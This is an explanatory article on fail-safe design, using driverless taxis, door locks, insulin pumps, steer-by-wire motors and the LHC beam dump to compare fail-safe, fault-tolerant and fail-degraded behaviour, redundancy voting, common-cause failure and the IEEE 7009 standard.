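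A deadline is still a crude measure, because a quick response is worth having even when it comes too late to prevent an accident. With the pedestrian 15 metres away, a working taxi that braked at once would still hit them at about 7 m/s. The taxi with the failed sensor, braking after a 0.6-second delay, would hit them at about 12 m/s. Both taxis miss the deadline, but the slower impact is much more survivable.

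### Staying in the safe state

The taxi's cracked connector may close again as the car comes to rest. If the software then treats the sensor as healthy, the taxi will drive off and brake again at the next pothole, perhaps with a lorry behind it. To prevent this, two textbooks on automotive electronics and software, which Stolte and colleagues cite, require a fail-safe system to leave its safe state only after some additional measure, such as an external reset.

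A fail-safe system must keep itself in the safe state after reaching it. John Knight, in a textbook on dependable computing, observes that a system which shuts down when it detects an error still provides a kind of service by remaining silent. According to one of the automotive textbooks, a *fail-silent* component, which gives either correct output or none, should also stop reacting to input after it fails, because a stray command could otherwise wake it up. A taxi stopped on a hill also needs a brake that holds without power, since hydraulic pressure can leak away, much as the air did from the brakes of the train parked above Lac-Mégantic.

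A stop that nobody can undo is also dangerous, because the taxi may be blocking a fire engine or standing in rising floodwater. The requirement allows the taxi to move again, as long as designers prevent it from being released by accident. They can let it drive slowly to the kerb or let remote staff take control, provided they specify in advance who may release it and after what checks.

On a railway the crew made those checks. If software makes them instead, the test has to reproduce the conditions of the failure. For example, a connector that loses contact when the taxi hits a pothole will pass any test the taxi runs while parked.

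### Two hard cases: a door lock and an insulin pump

An electromagnetic lock needs current to keep a door shut. When the current stops, the door unlocks, and the trade calls such a lock *fail-safe*. In a *fail-secure* lock, a spring or latch holds the bolt without power, and the lock needs current to release it. A door should unlock in a fire and stay locked during a burglary, but each type of lock responds to a power cut the same way in both situations.

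The lock therefore cannot be classified by itself. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling industry glossary, quotes a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization on the same point: components only have ways of failing, and those ways become safe or dangerous when someone builds the components into a safety system. For example, a valve's failure to close is dangerous only where safety depends on closing it.

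The two names also reflect a choice about what counts as harm. Under the narrow definition in ISO 26262, which counts only injury to people, an open door during a burglary does no harm, and "open" is plainly the safe state. A laboratory that stores dangerous viruses would not consider "open" safe. Burglars, unlike cracked connectors, can also cut the power on purpose, so an estimate of how often the supply fails by chance is of little use in predicting how often someone will attack it.

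Builders often avoid the dilemma by treating the two sides of the door differently. A fail-secure lock keeps people out even when the power fails, and a mechanical handle on the inside always lets people leave. This does not work for every door. People escaping down a smoky staircase may need to get back onto another floor through a door that is normally locked from the stairs.

The magnetic lock opens when it loses current, without any detection and fast enough for a fire. But "fail-safe" here covers only loss of current, not a door that has warped in its frame. Building owners also add batteries so that a power cut does not unlock everything, which defeats the fail-safe action just as extra batteries defeated some railway track circuits. The fire alarm then has to cut the current to the lock itself. If the alarm's contact closes again during the fire, the door relocks, unless the installer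 has arranged for the lock to stay released until someone resets the system.

An insulin pump is a harder case because its safe state is safe only for a limited time. People with type 1 diabetes wear these pumps to deliver small amounts of fast-acting insulin under the skin, day and night. If a fault keeps the motor running, the overdose can lower blood sugar far enough to cause unconsciousness or death. Stopping the motor prevents this, but pump users usually have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so after several hours without delivery they risk ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

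A stopped insulin pump is safe for hours, provided that an alarm goes off and the wearer wakes up, understands it and has a syringe or insulin pen nearby. An unqualified claim that the pump "fails safe by stopping" leaves out that the safe state depends on the wearer.

An insulin pump can be slow to detect a blocked tube. Many pumps detect a blockage from rising pressure, which builds slowly when little insulin is flowing. If two units of undelivered insulin must collect before the alarm sounds, that takes two hours at one unit an hour, and four hours at an overnight rate of half a unit an hour. By then, the wearer may have little time to act before becoming ill.

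Insulin pumps that read a glucose sensor and adjust the dose automatically are autonomous systems, since nobody approves each adjustment. Some can suspend insulin when blood sugar falls too low and restart it after two hours if the wearer does not respond. The automatic restart makes sense because the suspension itself becomes dangerous with time and the designers set the restart rule in advance, even though restarting seems to break the rule about holding the safe state. When the glucose sensor fails, many of these pumps return to a preset dose instead of stopping, which is closer to NASA's meaning of "fail-safe" than to Kopetz's.

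### IEEE 7009, a standard for autonomous systems

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes technical standards, has a standard on fail-safe design. It came out of an ethics programme for autonomous systems that IEEE launched in 2016. According to the project's authorisation form, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), systems that keep operating after a malfunction can harm users, society and the environment, so developers and operators needed clear criteria for ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations" safely and consistently.

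That wording implies that continued operation is the danger. This is true of a robot arm that swings at random, but the wording fits the mine drone poorly because the drone has to keep flying to fail safely.

*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) is a progress report from inside the project (the "P" marks a standard still in preparation). It traces failures to wear in components, stresses from the environment and the system's inadequate models of that environment. The last cause covers machines like the robotaxi behind the bus, which a claim about broken parts leaves out. The paper also works through two use cases, one from a highly regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one. The difference matters because any claim to be fail-safe requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. An outside authority can set that threshold and demand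 evidence in a highly regulated sector, but in a lightly regulated one the developer may be setting it for its own product.

The work took much longer than planned. In the 2017 form, about 30 people were expected to take part, with a first ballot in December 2018 and a finished draft in October 2019. The ballot began in November 2023 and ended in March 2024. According to IEEE (2024), its board approved the standard on 20 May 2024, and it was published on 5 July.

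In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, a short companion to the published standard, working group chair Ken Wallace calls the standard a "requirement-based framework" for designing systems that fail safely. The standard is free, and IEEE intends it for users and regulators as well as developers. The index terms in its catalogue entry (IEEE, 2024) include anomalous behaviour, hazardous situations, unacceptable risk and residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the design work is done. Index terms are not requirements, but these suggest an approach that starts from what the system does, whether or not a part has broken. Such an approach can cover more failures than a list of faults, provided that someone can first describe normal behaviour, which is easier for a door lock than for a taxi in city traffic.

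In the original 2017 scope, IEEE promised a way to test and certify how safely a system fails, with grades running "from weak to strong", and advice on improving systems that did badly. The scope that IEEE (2024) published with the finished standard omits that sentence but keeps the ones around it almost unchanged. The standard may still grade systems in some way, since a scope statement is only a summary, but IEEE no longer presents a scale as one of its main features. Some catalogues are out of date. StandICT.eu's *IEEE P7009*, an entry in a European listing of standards, still has the old scope and the status "under development".

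A single scale would have been difficult to build. One pump might detect nine out of ten kinds of failure but take an hour to do it, while another detects seven within a minute. Deciding which is "stronger" requires knowing how often each failure happens and how much harm an hour's delay does, and the answer could differ between a patient who lives alone and one in hospital.

The *7009X Evidence Base* (2024) is a public list of references that the working group used while developing the standard. Wallace counts 505 sources in the list, which links to them but does not reproduce them. Of these, 365 are systematic reviews of earlier research, 70 are individual empirical studies, 44 are standards, 20 are summaries and 6 are sources of operational information.

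The total overstates the number of sources behind the standard, because it includes sources for a planned extension. The first formal version, from December 2022, had 263 sources, and the version from June 2023, a few months before the ballot, had 322. Wallace also warns that a source's presence on the list does not mean it influenced the standard. The list shows what the group could consult, but it does not link particular requirements to particular findings. It also cannot show whether systems built to the standard fail more safely than others, which would take records of how they behave in use.

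The extension, P7009.1, is IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, and it covers interventions when a system already in operation behaves anomalously. These would be part of a *safety management system*, an organisation's standing arrangements for finding and controlling risks. The search terms that Wallace lists for the extension include "near miss", "accident" and "learn from incident", which suggests that the group wants operators to learn from failures as well as survive them. The operator of a taxi fleet, for example, might withdraw every car with the same type of connector after the first connector cracks, which no individual taxi could do.

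IEEE authorised the extension on 12 November 2024 and lists it as an active project, which means that the text is still in preparation.

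## Fail-safe and fault tolerance

Of the two taxis described earlier, the one that stops when its front sensor fails is fail-safe, and the one that switches to a spare sensor is fault-tolerant. Fault tolerance keeps a system working after a fault, while fail-safe design gives up the system's function to preserve safety. Both deal with failures, whereas robustness is the ability to cope with unusual conditions when every part works.

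Fail-safe design and fault tolerance overlap. Many engineers count fail-safe behaviour as a kind of fault tolerance, and a driverless vehicle often cannot fail safely unless some of its parts tolerate faults.

### Two ideas or one scale

The proton beams of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, can damage the machine if they stray. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) considers faults in the equipment that protects the machine. Fault-tolerant equipment keeps protecting the machine after a fault, whereas fail-safe equipment stops operation. It does this by withdrawing a *permit*, a yes-or-no signal without which the beam may not circulate.

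Sakharov distinguishes fault tolerance from fail-safe design but calls them "complementary". Redundancy can keep the protection working after one component breaks, while fail-safe logic determines what happens once the protection is no longer reliable. The danger is a hidden loss of protection, where the equipment has stopped working but the permit still reads "yes". Nobody may notice until another fault makes the protection necessary.

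Computer scientists often put fail-safe behaviour inside fault tolerance. Gärtner (1999), in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing*, starts from a loose definition, in which a fault-tolerant system behaves in a well-defined way once faults occur. He then separates two kinds of requirement. A *safety property* rules out something bad, such as traffic lights at a crossroads showing green in two conflicting directions. A *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually, such as every waiting car getting a green light. A fault can cost the system either property, both or neither:

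| After the fault | Every waiting car eventually gets a green light | Cars may wait for ever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicting directions never both show green | masking | fail-safe |
| Conflicting directions may both show green | non-masking | no fault tolerance |

*Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (2016) gives an example of a fail-safe system, a controller that turns every light red after an error. *A model of actors and grey failures* (2022) describes the same idea in terms of behaviour. A fail-safe process with faults does only what the healthy process could do, while a masking process also does everything the healthy process could do.

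Whether a program that does nothing passes this test depends on how the safety property is written. Gärtner counts any requirement as a safety property if an observer could see it violated within a finite time. "The taxi starts braking within one second of losing its sensor" therefore qualifies, and a taxi whose computer does nothing would violate it.

Stolte and colleagues also introduce fail-safe as a form of fault tolerance, but their definitions do not fit together well. They adopt the ISO 26262 definition, under which a fault-tolerant system delivers a specified function in the presence of specified faults, but they define a fail-safe system as one that ceases its function. Their umbrella term, *fault tolerance regime*, covers any behaviour in the presence of faults, including unsafe behaviour, so classifying fail-safe as such a regime does not establish whether a fail-safe system tolerates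 faults.

The choice of definition matters in a contract. Taxis that stop as soon as a connector breaks would satisfy an order for fault-tolerant taxis under Gärtner's definition, but not under the one in ISO 26262.

Much of the disagreement disappears once writers say which function they mean. A taxi that brakes to a stop after its sensor fails no longer carries its passenger but can still brake, so it is fail-safe with respect to transport and fault-tolerant with respect to braking. Sakharov means the function of protecting the accelerator, whereas a taxi company would usually mean the trip.

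The ISO 26262 definition is better for claims about machines, because a buyer would pay different prices for a taxi that finishes its trips and one that stops safely. A scale is still useful for describing what one system does as faults accumulate. In Gärtner's example, the ground control system for the Ariane 5 rocket could keep running after one component failure but would stop in a safe state after two in succession, because protecting the cargo and the launch site then mattered more than launching.

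### Five classes of behaviour

Stolte and colleagues classify a system's behaviour by four criteria: whether a fault is present, whether the system can be in a safe state despite it, whether the system still provides its function, and how well it does so. They apply these criteria to a *fault combination*, written f, which is the set of faults present at the same time. The set is empty when there are no faults.

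The safe state and the function together determine the system's *operability*, o(f), which has three possible values:

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified function;
- o(f) = 0 if the system is in a safe state but does not provide that function;
- o(f) = −1 in every other case.

A system can have an operability of −1 without being wrecked. For example, a taxi that keeps driving at full speed using a stale measurement still carries its passenger, but its operability is −1 because it is not in a safe state.

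For systems that still provide their function, Stolte and colleagues compare two quantities. *Nominal performance*, p_nom, is the performance that engineers expect from the system without faults. *Available performance*, p_a(f), is what the system has left when the faults in f are present. Performance here can mean how much the system does, how well, how promptly or under which circumstances. The comparison completes the taxonomy:

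| Class | Fault present? | o(f) | Performance | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational | no | 1 | p_a ≥ p_nom | The taxi drives normally |
| Fail-operational | yes | 1 | p_a ≥ p_nom | An equally good spare sensor takes over |
| Fail-degraded | yes | 1 | p_a < p_nom | A weaker spare takes over and the taxi slows down |
| Fail-safe | yes | 0 | not compared | The taxi stops safely and stays there |
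| Fail-unsafe | yes | −1 | not compared | The taxi drives on with a stale measurement |

A car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver continue at reduced speed after a fault, is fail-degraded. The lower speed often keeps such a system safe. With the braking delay of 0.6 seconds and the deceleration of 6 metres per second squared used earlier, the taxi needs about 28 metres to stop from 15 m/s, but just over 19 metres from 12 m/s. If its spare sensor has a range of only 20 metres, the taxi is fail-degraded when the driving software slows to 12 m/s and fail-unsafe when the software stays at 15 m/s.

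Other engineers use "fail-operational" more loosely. Kopetz requires only a minimal level of service after a failure, and some car engineers whom Stolte and colleagues cite use the term for a system that keeps its core function just long enough to reach a safe state. A supplier of "fail-operational steering" might therefore promise normal steering for the rest of the trip, or only enough steering to reach the kerb.

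Whether a system is fail-operational, fail-safe or fail-unsafe depends on the combination of faults. The same taxi could be fail-operational when it loses its main sensor, fail-safe when it loses the spare as well, and fail-unsafe when it loses both sensors and its brakes. A claim that the taxi is fail-operational or fail-safe therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the faults.

### Two motors on one steering rack

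Stolte and colleagues demonstrate the taxonomy on *steer-by-wire*, in which electronics alone set the angle of a car's wheels. A control unit works out how much torque (turning force) the steering needs. It divides this between two electric motors, A and B, which act on the same steering rack, so the total torque is

τ = τ_A + τ_B

Motor A has a fault, and a built-in mechanism puts it into a torque-free condition, so τ_A = 0. The motor no longer performs its function but is in a defined condition. It is therefore fail-safe for this fault, provided that the rest of the system can handle a motor that produces no torque, which depends on motor B.

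Suppose, with invented figures, that the car needs up to 100 units of torque in either direction:

- If B can supply 100 units or more, the steering is fail-operational. The car steers as well as it is supposed to, and the systems around the steering need not adapt.
- If B can supply only 60 units, and that is enough to drive safely within tighter limits, the steering is fail-degraded.
- If B can supply only 20 units, and that is too little to control the moving car, the steering is fail-unsafe.

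Motor A behaves the same way each time. Nominal performance is the 100 units that the application requires. In the fail-operational design, the two healthy motors can together supply at least 200 units, so the car can lose one motor without losing performance.

The steering can tolerate the loss of a motor only because a failed motor produces no torque. If motor A instead jammed while pushing left with 100 units of torque, motor B would need all its own torque to cancel the push and would have none left for steering.

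If B then fails in the same way, producing no torque, the car has no powered steering. Both motors have failed as designed, but at speed the steering as a whole is fail-unsafe. An engineer therefore cannot show that a system is fail-safe just by showing that its parts are. The example also assumes that the control unit is fail-operational, since a single faulty control unit could send wrong commands to both motors.

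Stolte and colleagues describe the foundation of their scheme as mainly theoretical, because they built it by reconciling standards and earlier publications, and nobody had yet validated it in the series development of a safety-critical product. They also question whether it is practicable to divide faults in a complex system into separate, countable items. For example, a motor that loses a little torque each month has no obvious moment at which it becomes faulty, and it may weaken further after engineers have assigned it a class.

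The fail-degraded class is also very broad. Stolte and colleagues measure a driverless vehicle's performance by which trips it can make and how well it makes them, with travel time and comfort among the possible measures of quality. A fault that makes the ride slightly rougher would then put the vehicle in the same class as a fault that prevents it from driving in half the city. An operator deciding whether to withdraw the vehicle from service needs the performance figures as well as the class.

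### Where silence fits

The taxonomy leaves out *fail-silent*, the term for a component that gives either correct output or none. Stolte and colleagues argue that engineers do not distinguish it sharply from fail-safe, and that a system with no output at all is hard to imagine. If a system normally transmits all the time, its sudden silence conveys information. A system that acts only rarely, such as electronic stability control, usually has a warning light to show that it has shut down.

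*Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (Dantas and Nigam, 2021) treats fail-safe as the middle of three levels of fault tolerance, which are, from lowest to highest, fail-silent, fail-safe and fail-operational. A fail-silent function shuts down when it fails, so its wrong results cannot spread. A fail-safe function must also switch to a safe state. A fail-operational function must keep working at the same level of safety after a specified number of faults.

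Dantas and Nigam's main example, a car's headlamp system, shows why silence and safety need separate names. The system switches automatically between high and low beam when another car approaches. They rate headlamps that go out during night driving as a more serious hazard than headlamps that drop to low beam on an empty road. A headlamp that went dark whenever its controller failed would be silent but dangerous. Falling back to low beam is safer, but the lamp has to keep shining.

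Fail-silence is most useful between components. If two computers calculate the taxi's path and each is fail-silent, the brakes and steering can follow whichever one is still transmitting. If either computer might instead transmit a wrong path, a disagreement shows that something has failed but not which computer is correct. The taxi can stop in response, but to continue it needs more information, such as the output of a third computer.

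A pair of ordinary computers can also form one fail-silent unit if a circuit compares their results and blocks the output when they differ. Two such pairs can keep the taxi running after one computer fails, but this requires four computers instead of one. Like a watchdog, the comparing circuit can jam and would then let wrong results through.

### Buying safety or availability

Avižienis and colleagues treat safety as an attribute of a dependable system and fault tolerance as a means of achieving such attributes. Another attribute is availability, roughly the share of time a system is ready for use. The same spare parts can improve either safety or availability.

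These spares can also be software. Gärtner describes a program that keeps switching a number between 1 and 2, and a fault that can set the number to 0. Adding the instruction "if the number is 0, set it to 1" lets the program recover. This instruction is redundant because the program never uses it in normal operation. Gärtner argues that no useful program can tolerate faults without some redundancy of this kind. The instruction handles only 0, so the program could not recover if the number became 3.

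Protective systems usually get redundancy from extra sensors, whose signals must then be combined. Willeke (2016), in *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities*, describes a device with two sensors that can shut it down. If either sensor's alarm is enough, the device is well protected, but false signals cause unnecessary shutdowns. If both must raise the alarm, false shutdowns are rare, but one faulty sensor can allow the device to be damaged. Willeke calls only the first arrangement fail-safe and recommends a third sensor to ease this trade-off.

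This example uses invented figures to show how large the effect can be. Suppose the taxi has several monitoring channels that can each detect a failed front sensor and signal for a stop. Each channel has a 0.01 probability of missing a real failure and a 0.02 probability per year of raising a false alarm. A false alarm can cause a *false stop*, which is a fail-safe response when nothing has failed. Assume for now that the channels fail independently and that a false alarm persists until a yearly inspection.

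| The taxi stops when | Probability of missing a real failure | Probability of a false stop in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| its only channel calls for it | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| either of two channels does (1-out-of-2) | 0.01² = 0.0001 | 1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04 |
| both of two channels do (2-out-of-2) | 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02 | 0.02² = 0.0004 |
| any two of three channels do (2-out-of-3) | about 3 × 0.01² = 0.0003 | about 3 × 0.02² = 0.0012 |

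The two-channel designs can use identical equipment and differ only in the rule that combines the signals. In 10,000 real sensor failures, 1-out-of-2 voting would miss about one and 2-out-of-2 voting about 200. In a fleet of 1,000 taxis, however, 1-out-of-2 voting would cause about 40 false stops a year, and 2-out-of-2 voting fewer than one. A taxi with two channels and 2-out-of-2 voting is roughly twice as likely to miss a failure as a taxi with one channel.

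With 2-out-of-3 voting, the taxi misses about three failures in 10,000 and the fleet has about one false stop a year. Both figures are slightly worse than the best two-channel figure in their column but far better than the worst. The design needs a third channel and a dependable voting circuit.

False stops can also cause harm, so the right balance depends on more than the operator's convenience. The LHC's designers faced a similar choice. According to *Beam Loss Monitors at LHC* (2016), adding components to make operation safer reduces the machine's availability, because a fault in the safety system should also put the machine in a fail-safe state. Reliable components, voting and checks for slow drift recover some of the lost availability.

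The figures also depend on how soon somebody repairs a broken channel. Willeke gives a formula for two redundant components that inspectors check at regular intervals:

MTBF_pair = MTBF² / t_c

MTBF is each component's mean time between failures, and t_c is the time between checks, which must be much shorter than the MTBF. Willeke's example has two components that each fail every 480 hours on average. With daily checks, the probability that both fail within the same day is (24/480)², or 1 in 400, so the pair fails about once in 9,600 hours. Checking every two days would halve that interval to 4,800 hours. Without checks, the first failure may go unnoticed, as broken spars did inside the Boeing 707 tailplanes, leaving only one working component.

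Willeke also suggests changing the shutdown threshold over a device's life. Operators can start with a cautious threshold while they have little experience and relax it later to reduce false stops. For the taxi, that might mean waiting for more missed measurements, which would also delay braking.

### When every channel fails together

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if one channel's failure says nothing about the other's. Real channels often share a power supply, a network, a piece of software or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several channels at once. Sakharov gives a simple formula for two protective barriers:

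P ≈ q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

P is the probability that both barriers fail when needed, and q_cc is the probability that a common cause makes both fail. The terms q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the first and second barriers fail independently, from other causes.

Suppose that 10% of each monitoring channel's missed failures have a cause that affects every channel. Then q_cc is 0.001, and about 0.009 remains for each channel's independent failures. For 1-out-of-2 voting,

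P ≈ 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

That is about eleven times the figure for independent channels. The figure for 2-out-of-3 voting rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0012, so its disadvantage in missed failures almost disappears. Adding identical channels hardly helps. If any one of three channels could stop the taxi, assuming independence would give one missed failure in a million, but the common cause alone keeps the true figure at about one in a thousand.

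The first flight of Ariane 5, in June 1996, failed in this way. The rocket had two guidance units with the same hardware and software. A number in the software grew too large for the space the programmers had allowed for it, and the backup unit shut itself down. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The designers had chosen shutdown as the response because they expected random hardware faults, which would normally leave the other unit working. The active unit still sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the rocket swerved and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

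Designers can reduce the danger of common-cause failure through *diversity*. For example, one channel can check the front sensor against a radar while another checks it against a camera. A bug in the radar's software is then unlikely to affect the camera. But Sakharov notes that diverse channels may still depend on the same equipment further along. Several different LHC monitors can detect a developing fault, yet they may all rely on one system to remove the beam. Likewise, if a taxi has three excellent monitors but only one brake circuit, a fault in that circuit can make all three ineffective.

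Engineers therefore have to examine the whole path from detection to action. Sakharov notes that testing the sensor or the logic alone does not show that the complete protection will work. For the taxi, a convincing test would be to make the front sensor repeat an old measurement and check that the wheels stop.

### What must keep working during a stop

The automatic railway brake needs little more than a valve and stored air to stop a train, because the rails guide the train. A driverless taxi has to steer while it brakes. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared from 15 metres per second takes 7.5 seconds and about 56 metres. Throughout that time the taxi needs brakes, steering, electrical power and usually some view of the road, and the fault that made it stop may be in any of them.

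When a lane-keeping system fails in a car with an attentive driver, it can often just show a warning and switch off, because the driver is a redundant channel of very different design and can take over the steering. Without such a driver, the car's own equipment has to tolerate the fault at least until the car has stopped.

Stolte and colleagues' driverless vehicle example has software for normal driving, a separate emergency-stop function called Safe Halt, and a selector that decides which of the two controls the vehicle's path. If the normal software fails so badly that it cannot bring the vehicle to a safe state, its own operability is −1, but the vehicle's is 0 if the emergency function stops it safely. The selector has to be fail-operational, because if it broke and kept passing on the faulty path, the vehicle would not follow the emergency path. The vehicle can therefore be fail-safe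 with a fail-unsafe part inside it, as long as a fault-tolerant part keeps the faulty output from controlling the vehicle.

The LHC has the same need on a larger scale. Its safe response to many faults is to *dump* the beam, using fast "kicker" magnets to push it out of the ring and into a block that absorbs it. *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016) gives the design rule that the kickers must fire if someone disconnects the cable that triggers them, so a missing signal leads to a stop, as on the railway.

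The cable rule does not help if the kickers themselves are broken. *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (2016) lists failures that would severely damage the accelerator and should never happen in its lifetime. One is a dump in which fewer than 14 of the 15 kickers fire, so the design allows for one missing magnet. Another is a dump in which fewer than 3 of the 10 *dilution kickers* fire. The dilution kickers spread the beam over the absorbing block so its energy is not concentrated in one spot. Several layers of redundancy guard against both failures.

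The dump system also monitors the conditions that a clean dump depends on, including electricity, vacuum and cooling, and dumps the beam when they start to deteriorate, while they are still good enough. A taxi could follow the same policy by stopping when the first of its two steering motors fails, while the other can still steer it to the kerb. Its steering would be fail-operational for the loss of one motor, but the taxi would be fail-safe, because its designers chose to use the remaining motor to pull over rather than finish the trip.

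Suppose each motor fails on average once in 10,000 hours and the two fail independently. If the taxi drives on for half an hour after losing one motor, the probability of losing the other before it arrives is about 1 in 20,000, compared with about 1 in 4.8 million if it stops in 7.5 seconds. Stopping quickly also lets designers use smaller backup equipment. A reserve battery that can run the brakes and steering for a minute may be enough for the taxi, whereas an airliner that loses a generator over the ocean may need backup power for hours.

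## Fail-safe, safety and risk

A taxi that pulls over when one of its steering motors fails is fail-safe for that failure. It may still be unsafe, because safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from every cause, and a failed motor is only one cause. Nor does a system have to be fail-safe to be safe. A short formula relates the two:

R = λp + r₀

R, the rate of harm, is how often somebody gets hurt per hour of operation. λ is the number of failures per hour, p is the probability that a failure hurts somebody, and r₀ is the rate of harm when nothing has failed. The formula treats every injury as equally severe. Engineers lower λ by making a system more reliable and lower p by making it fail-safe. Neither improvement reduces r₀, and a fail-safe that often stops the taxi for no reason increases it.

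### Safe, reliable and fail-safe

An airliner is safe but not fail-safe in the railway sense. If all its engines stop over the ocean, it cannot reach a safe state, so that failure is likely to cause harm. Flying is still safe because engineers have made such failures extremely rare.

A taxi can be fail-safe but unsafe. Suppose it stops correctly after every failure on its list, but its operator lets it drive at 20 m/s on a street where children play between parked cars. From that speed it needs 33 metres to brake on a dry road even when every part works, so the danger is all in r₀.

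Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a system can be reliable or safe without being both. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A chemical plant is reliable but unsafe if it produces its chemicals without interruption while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood.

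Leveson separates requirements, which come from the purpose of the organisation, from constraints on how it may pursue that purpose. Producing chemicals is a requirement and containing toxins is a constraint. This avoids the objection that a plant that poisons its neighbours is failing at part of its job. The distinction is partly a matter of classification, since an engineer could write every constraint into the specification. It is still useful, because the neighbours could learn very little about their risk from a single reliability figure that combines late deliveries with toxic leaks.

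Reliable parts can also make up an unsafe system. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999, probably crashed because its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded during the descent. The signal was normal, but the programmers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. Leveson points out that the legs and the software both met their requirements. More reliable parts would not have saved the lander, and a fail-safe triggered by a broken part would not have activated.

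A railway signal that goes to danger whenever the ballast is wet is unreliable but safe, though it may become unsafe if someone adds batteries to stop the false alarms. Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems*, also separate reliability from safety, but they loosely describe safety as meaning that a system "fails in a safe way", which would make the speeding taxi safe.

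Improving reliability can make a system more dangerous. In Leveson's example, a stronger tank bursts less often but may do more damage when it does burst, because the pressure inside is higher. She sees a similar conflict whenever designers must choose between switching to a fail-safe state and pursuing the system's objectives at greater risk.

### One means of safety among several

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and sorted them into four categories, one of which is "safe fail", their name for fail-safe design in the railway sense. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, illustrate the categories with familiar machines, and each has a counterpart in the taxi:

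| Category | Familiar example | Taxi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inherently safe design | An airship filled with something other than hydrogen | A top speed of 3 m/s, from which it can brake in 0.75 metres |
| Safety reserves | A structure that can bear more than its intended load | A sensor that sees well beyond the braking distance |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse, or a safety valve on a boiler | A stop when the sensor fails |
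| Procedural safeguards | Training, audits and warning signs | Regular inspection of the connectors |

Engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to controlling it. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, describes this as the recommended first step, for example using fireproof material instead of flammable material that somebody has to keep cool. ISO 12100, an international machinery standard, also puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and finally warnings and instructions. If the designer has removed a hazard, a failed detector or a forgotten step cannot bring it back. A fail-safe always depends on some part working when it is needed, even if that part is only a spring.

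Removing a hazard often removes the benefit too. A taxi limited to 3 m/s would need very little protection, but hardly anyone would pay to ride in it. Fail-safe design is therefore usually the second choice after removing the hazard, and is used for hazards that people accept because they want the benefits.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the same four categories to software that learns from examples. It treats inherently safe AI, the first choice, as a distant prospect and concentrates on safety margins and safe fail, for instance by checking the software's output for errors while the vehicle is running. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe another form of safe fail, the *reject option*, in which a program gives no answer when its confidence is low and a person decides instead. They add that this needs time. Where decisions take milliseconds,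 only something like a dead-man's switch will work, so a taxi with 1.4 seconds to spare cannot rely on asking a person.

### From a hazard to a fail-safe goal

A fail-safe goal should come out of an analysis of what could hurt people. Under ISO 26262, the taxi's engineers would go through four steps:

1. They analyse the hazards. The taxi may be moving without a current measurement of the lane ahead while a pedestrian is crossing. The injuries could be fatal, the taxi spends much of its time on such streets, and nobody on board can brake. Severity, exposure and controllability therefore all get the worst rating.
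2. They write a *safety goal*, which states what the whole vehicle must avoid: "The taxi must not continue driving without a current measurement of the lane ahead."
3. They choose a safe state, such as standing still outside the traffic lanes, and a deadline for starting to brake.
4. They set the required *integrity*, which is how dependably the protection has to work.

The standard combines the three ratings from the first step into a level from A to D, and the worst rating on all three gives D. For level D, the usual target for random hardware failures that violate the safety goal is fewer than one in 100 million hours. Suppose the taxi's front sensor fails once in 10,000 hours and its checks detect 99% of the failures. The taxi would then miss one failure per million hours, which is 100 times the target. To meet the target, it would need 99.99% detection coverage or another sensor that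 could take over.

Jenihhin and colleagues observe that engineers can measure how often a circuit develops faults but have to judge how serious the consequences are, which gives them some freedom to argue for a less critical classification. If the taxi's engineers rated exposure one step lower, the level would fall from D to C and the hardware target would become ten times less strict, even though the taxi and the street had not changed.

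The third step can also involve conflicting goals. Leveson's example is an automatic train door, which must stay closed unless the train is stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an evacuation. No single door position is safe in both situations, so engineers have to specify how the train will detect which situation applies.

Most of the safety work on an autonomous system concerns hazards other than component failures. McDermid and colleagues describe a process called SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). It begins with where the system will be used, because the same humanoid robot presents different hazards in a factory and in a retirement home. The engineers then look for hazards one scenario at a time, which they consider the only realistic way to identify them in such complicated surroundings.

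The engineers use these scenarios to develop a *safe operating concept*, an outline of how the system will stay safe in normal conditions, in difficult ones such as a sudden rainstorm, and after a failure. In a later phase, they work in the opposite direction, starting from individual failures, including wrong classifications by learned software, and determining how each would affect the system. They may then need to revise the concept. For example, the taxi cannot respond to a front sensor failure by pulling over if that failure leaves it unable to find a kerb.

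Another phase covers a system that has left its intended conditions when handing control to a person would be impracticable or unethical. For example, the taxi might need to stop in fog even though all its sensors work. The fail-safe response that engineers designed for failures can then reduce r₀ as well as p, provided that the taxi detects the fog.

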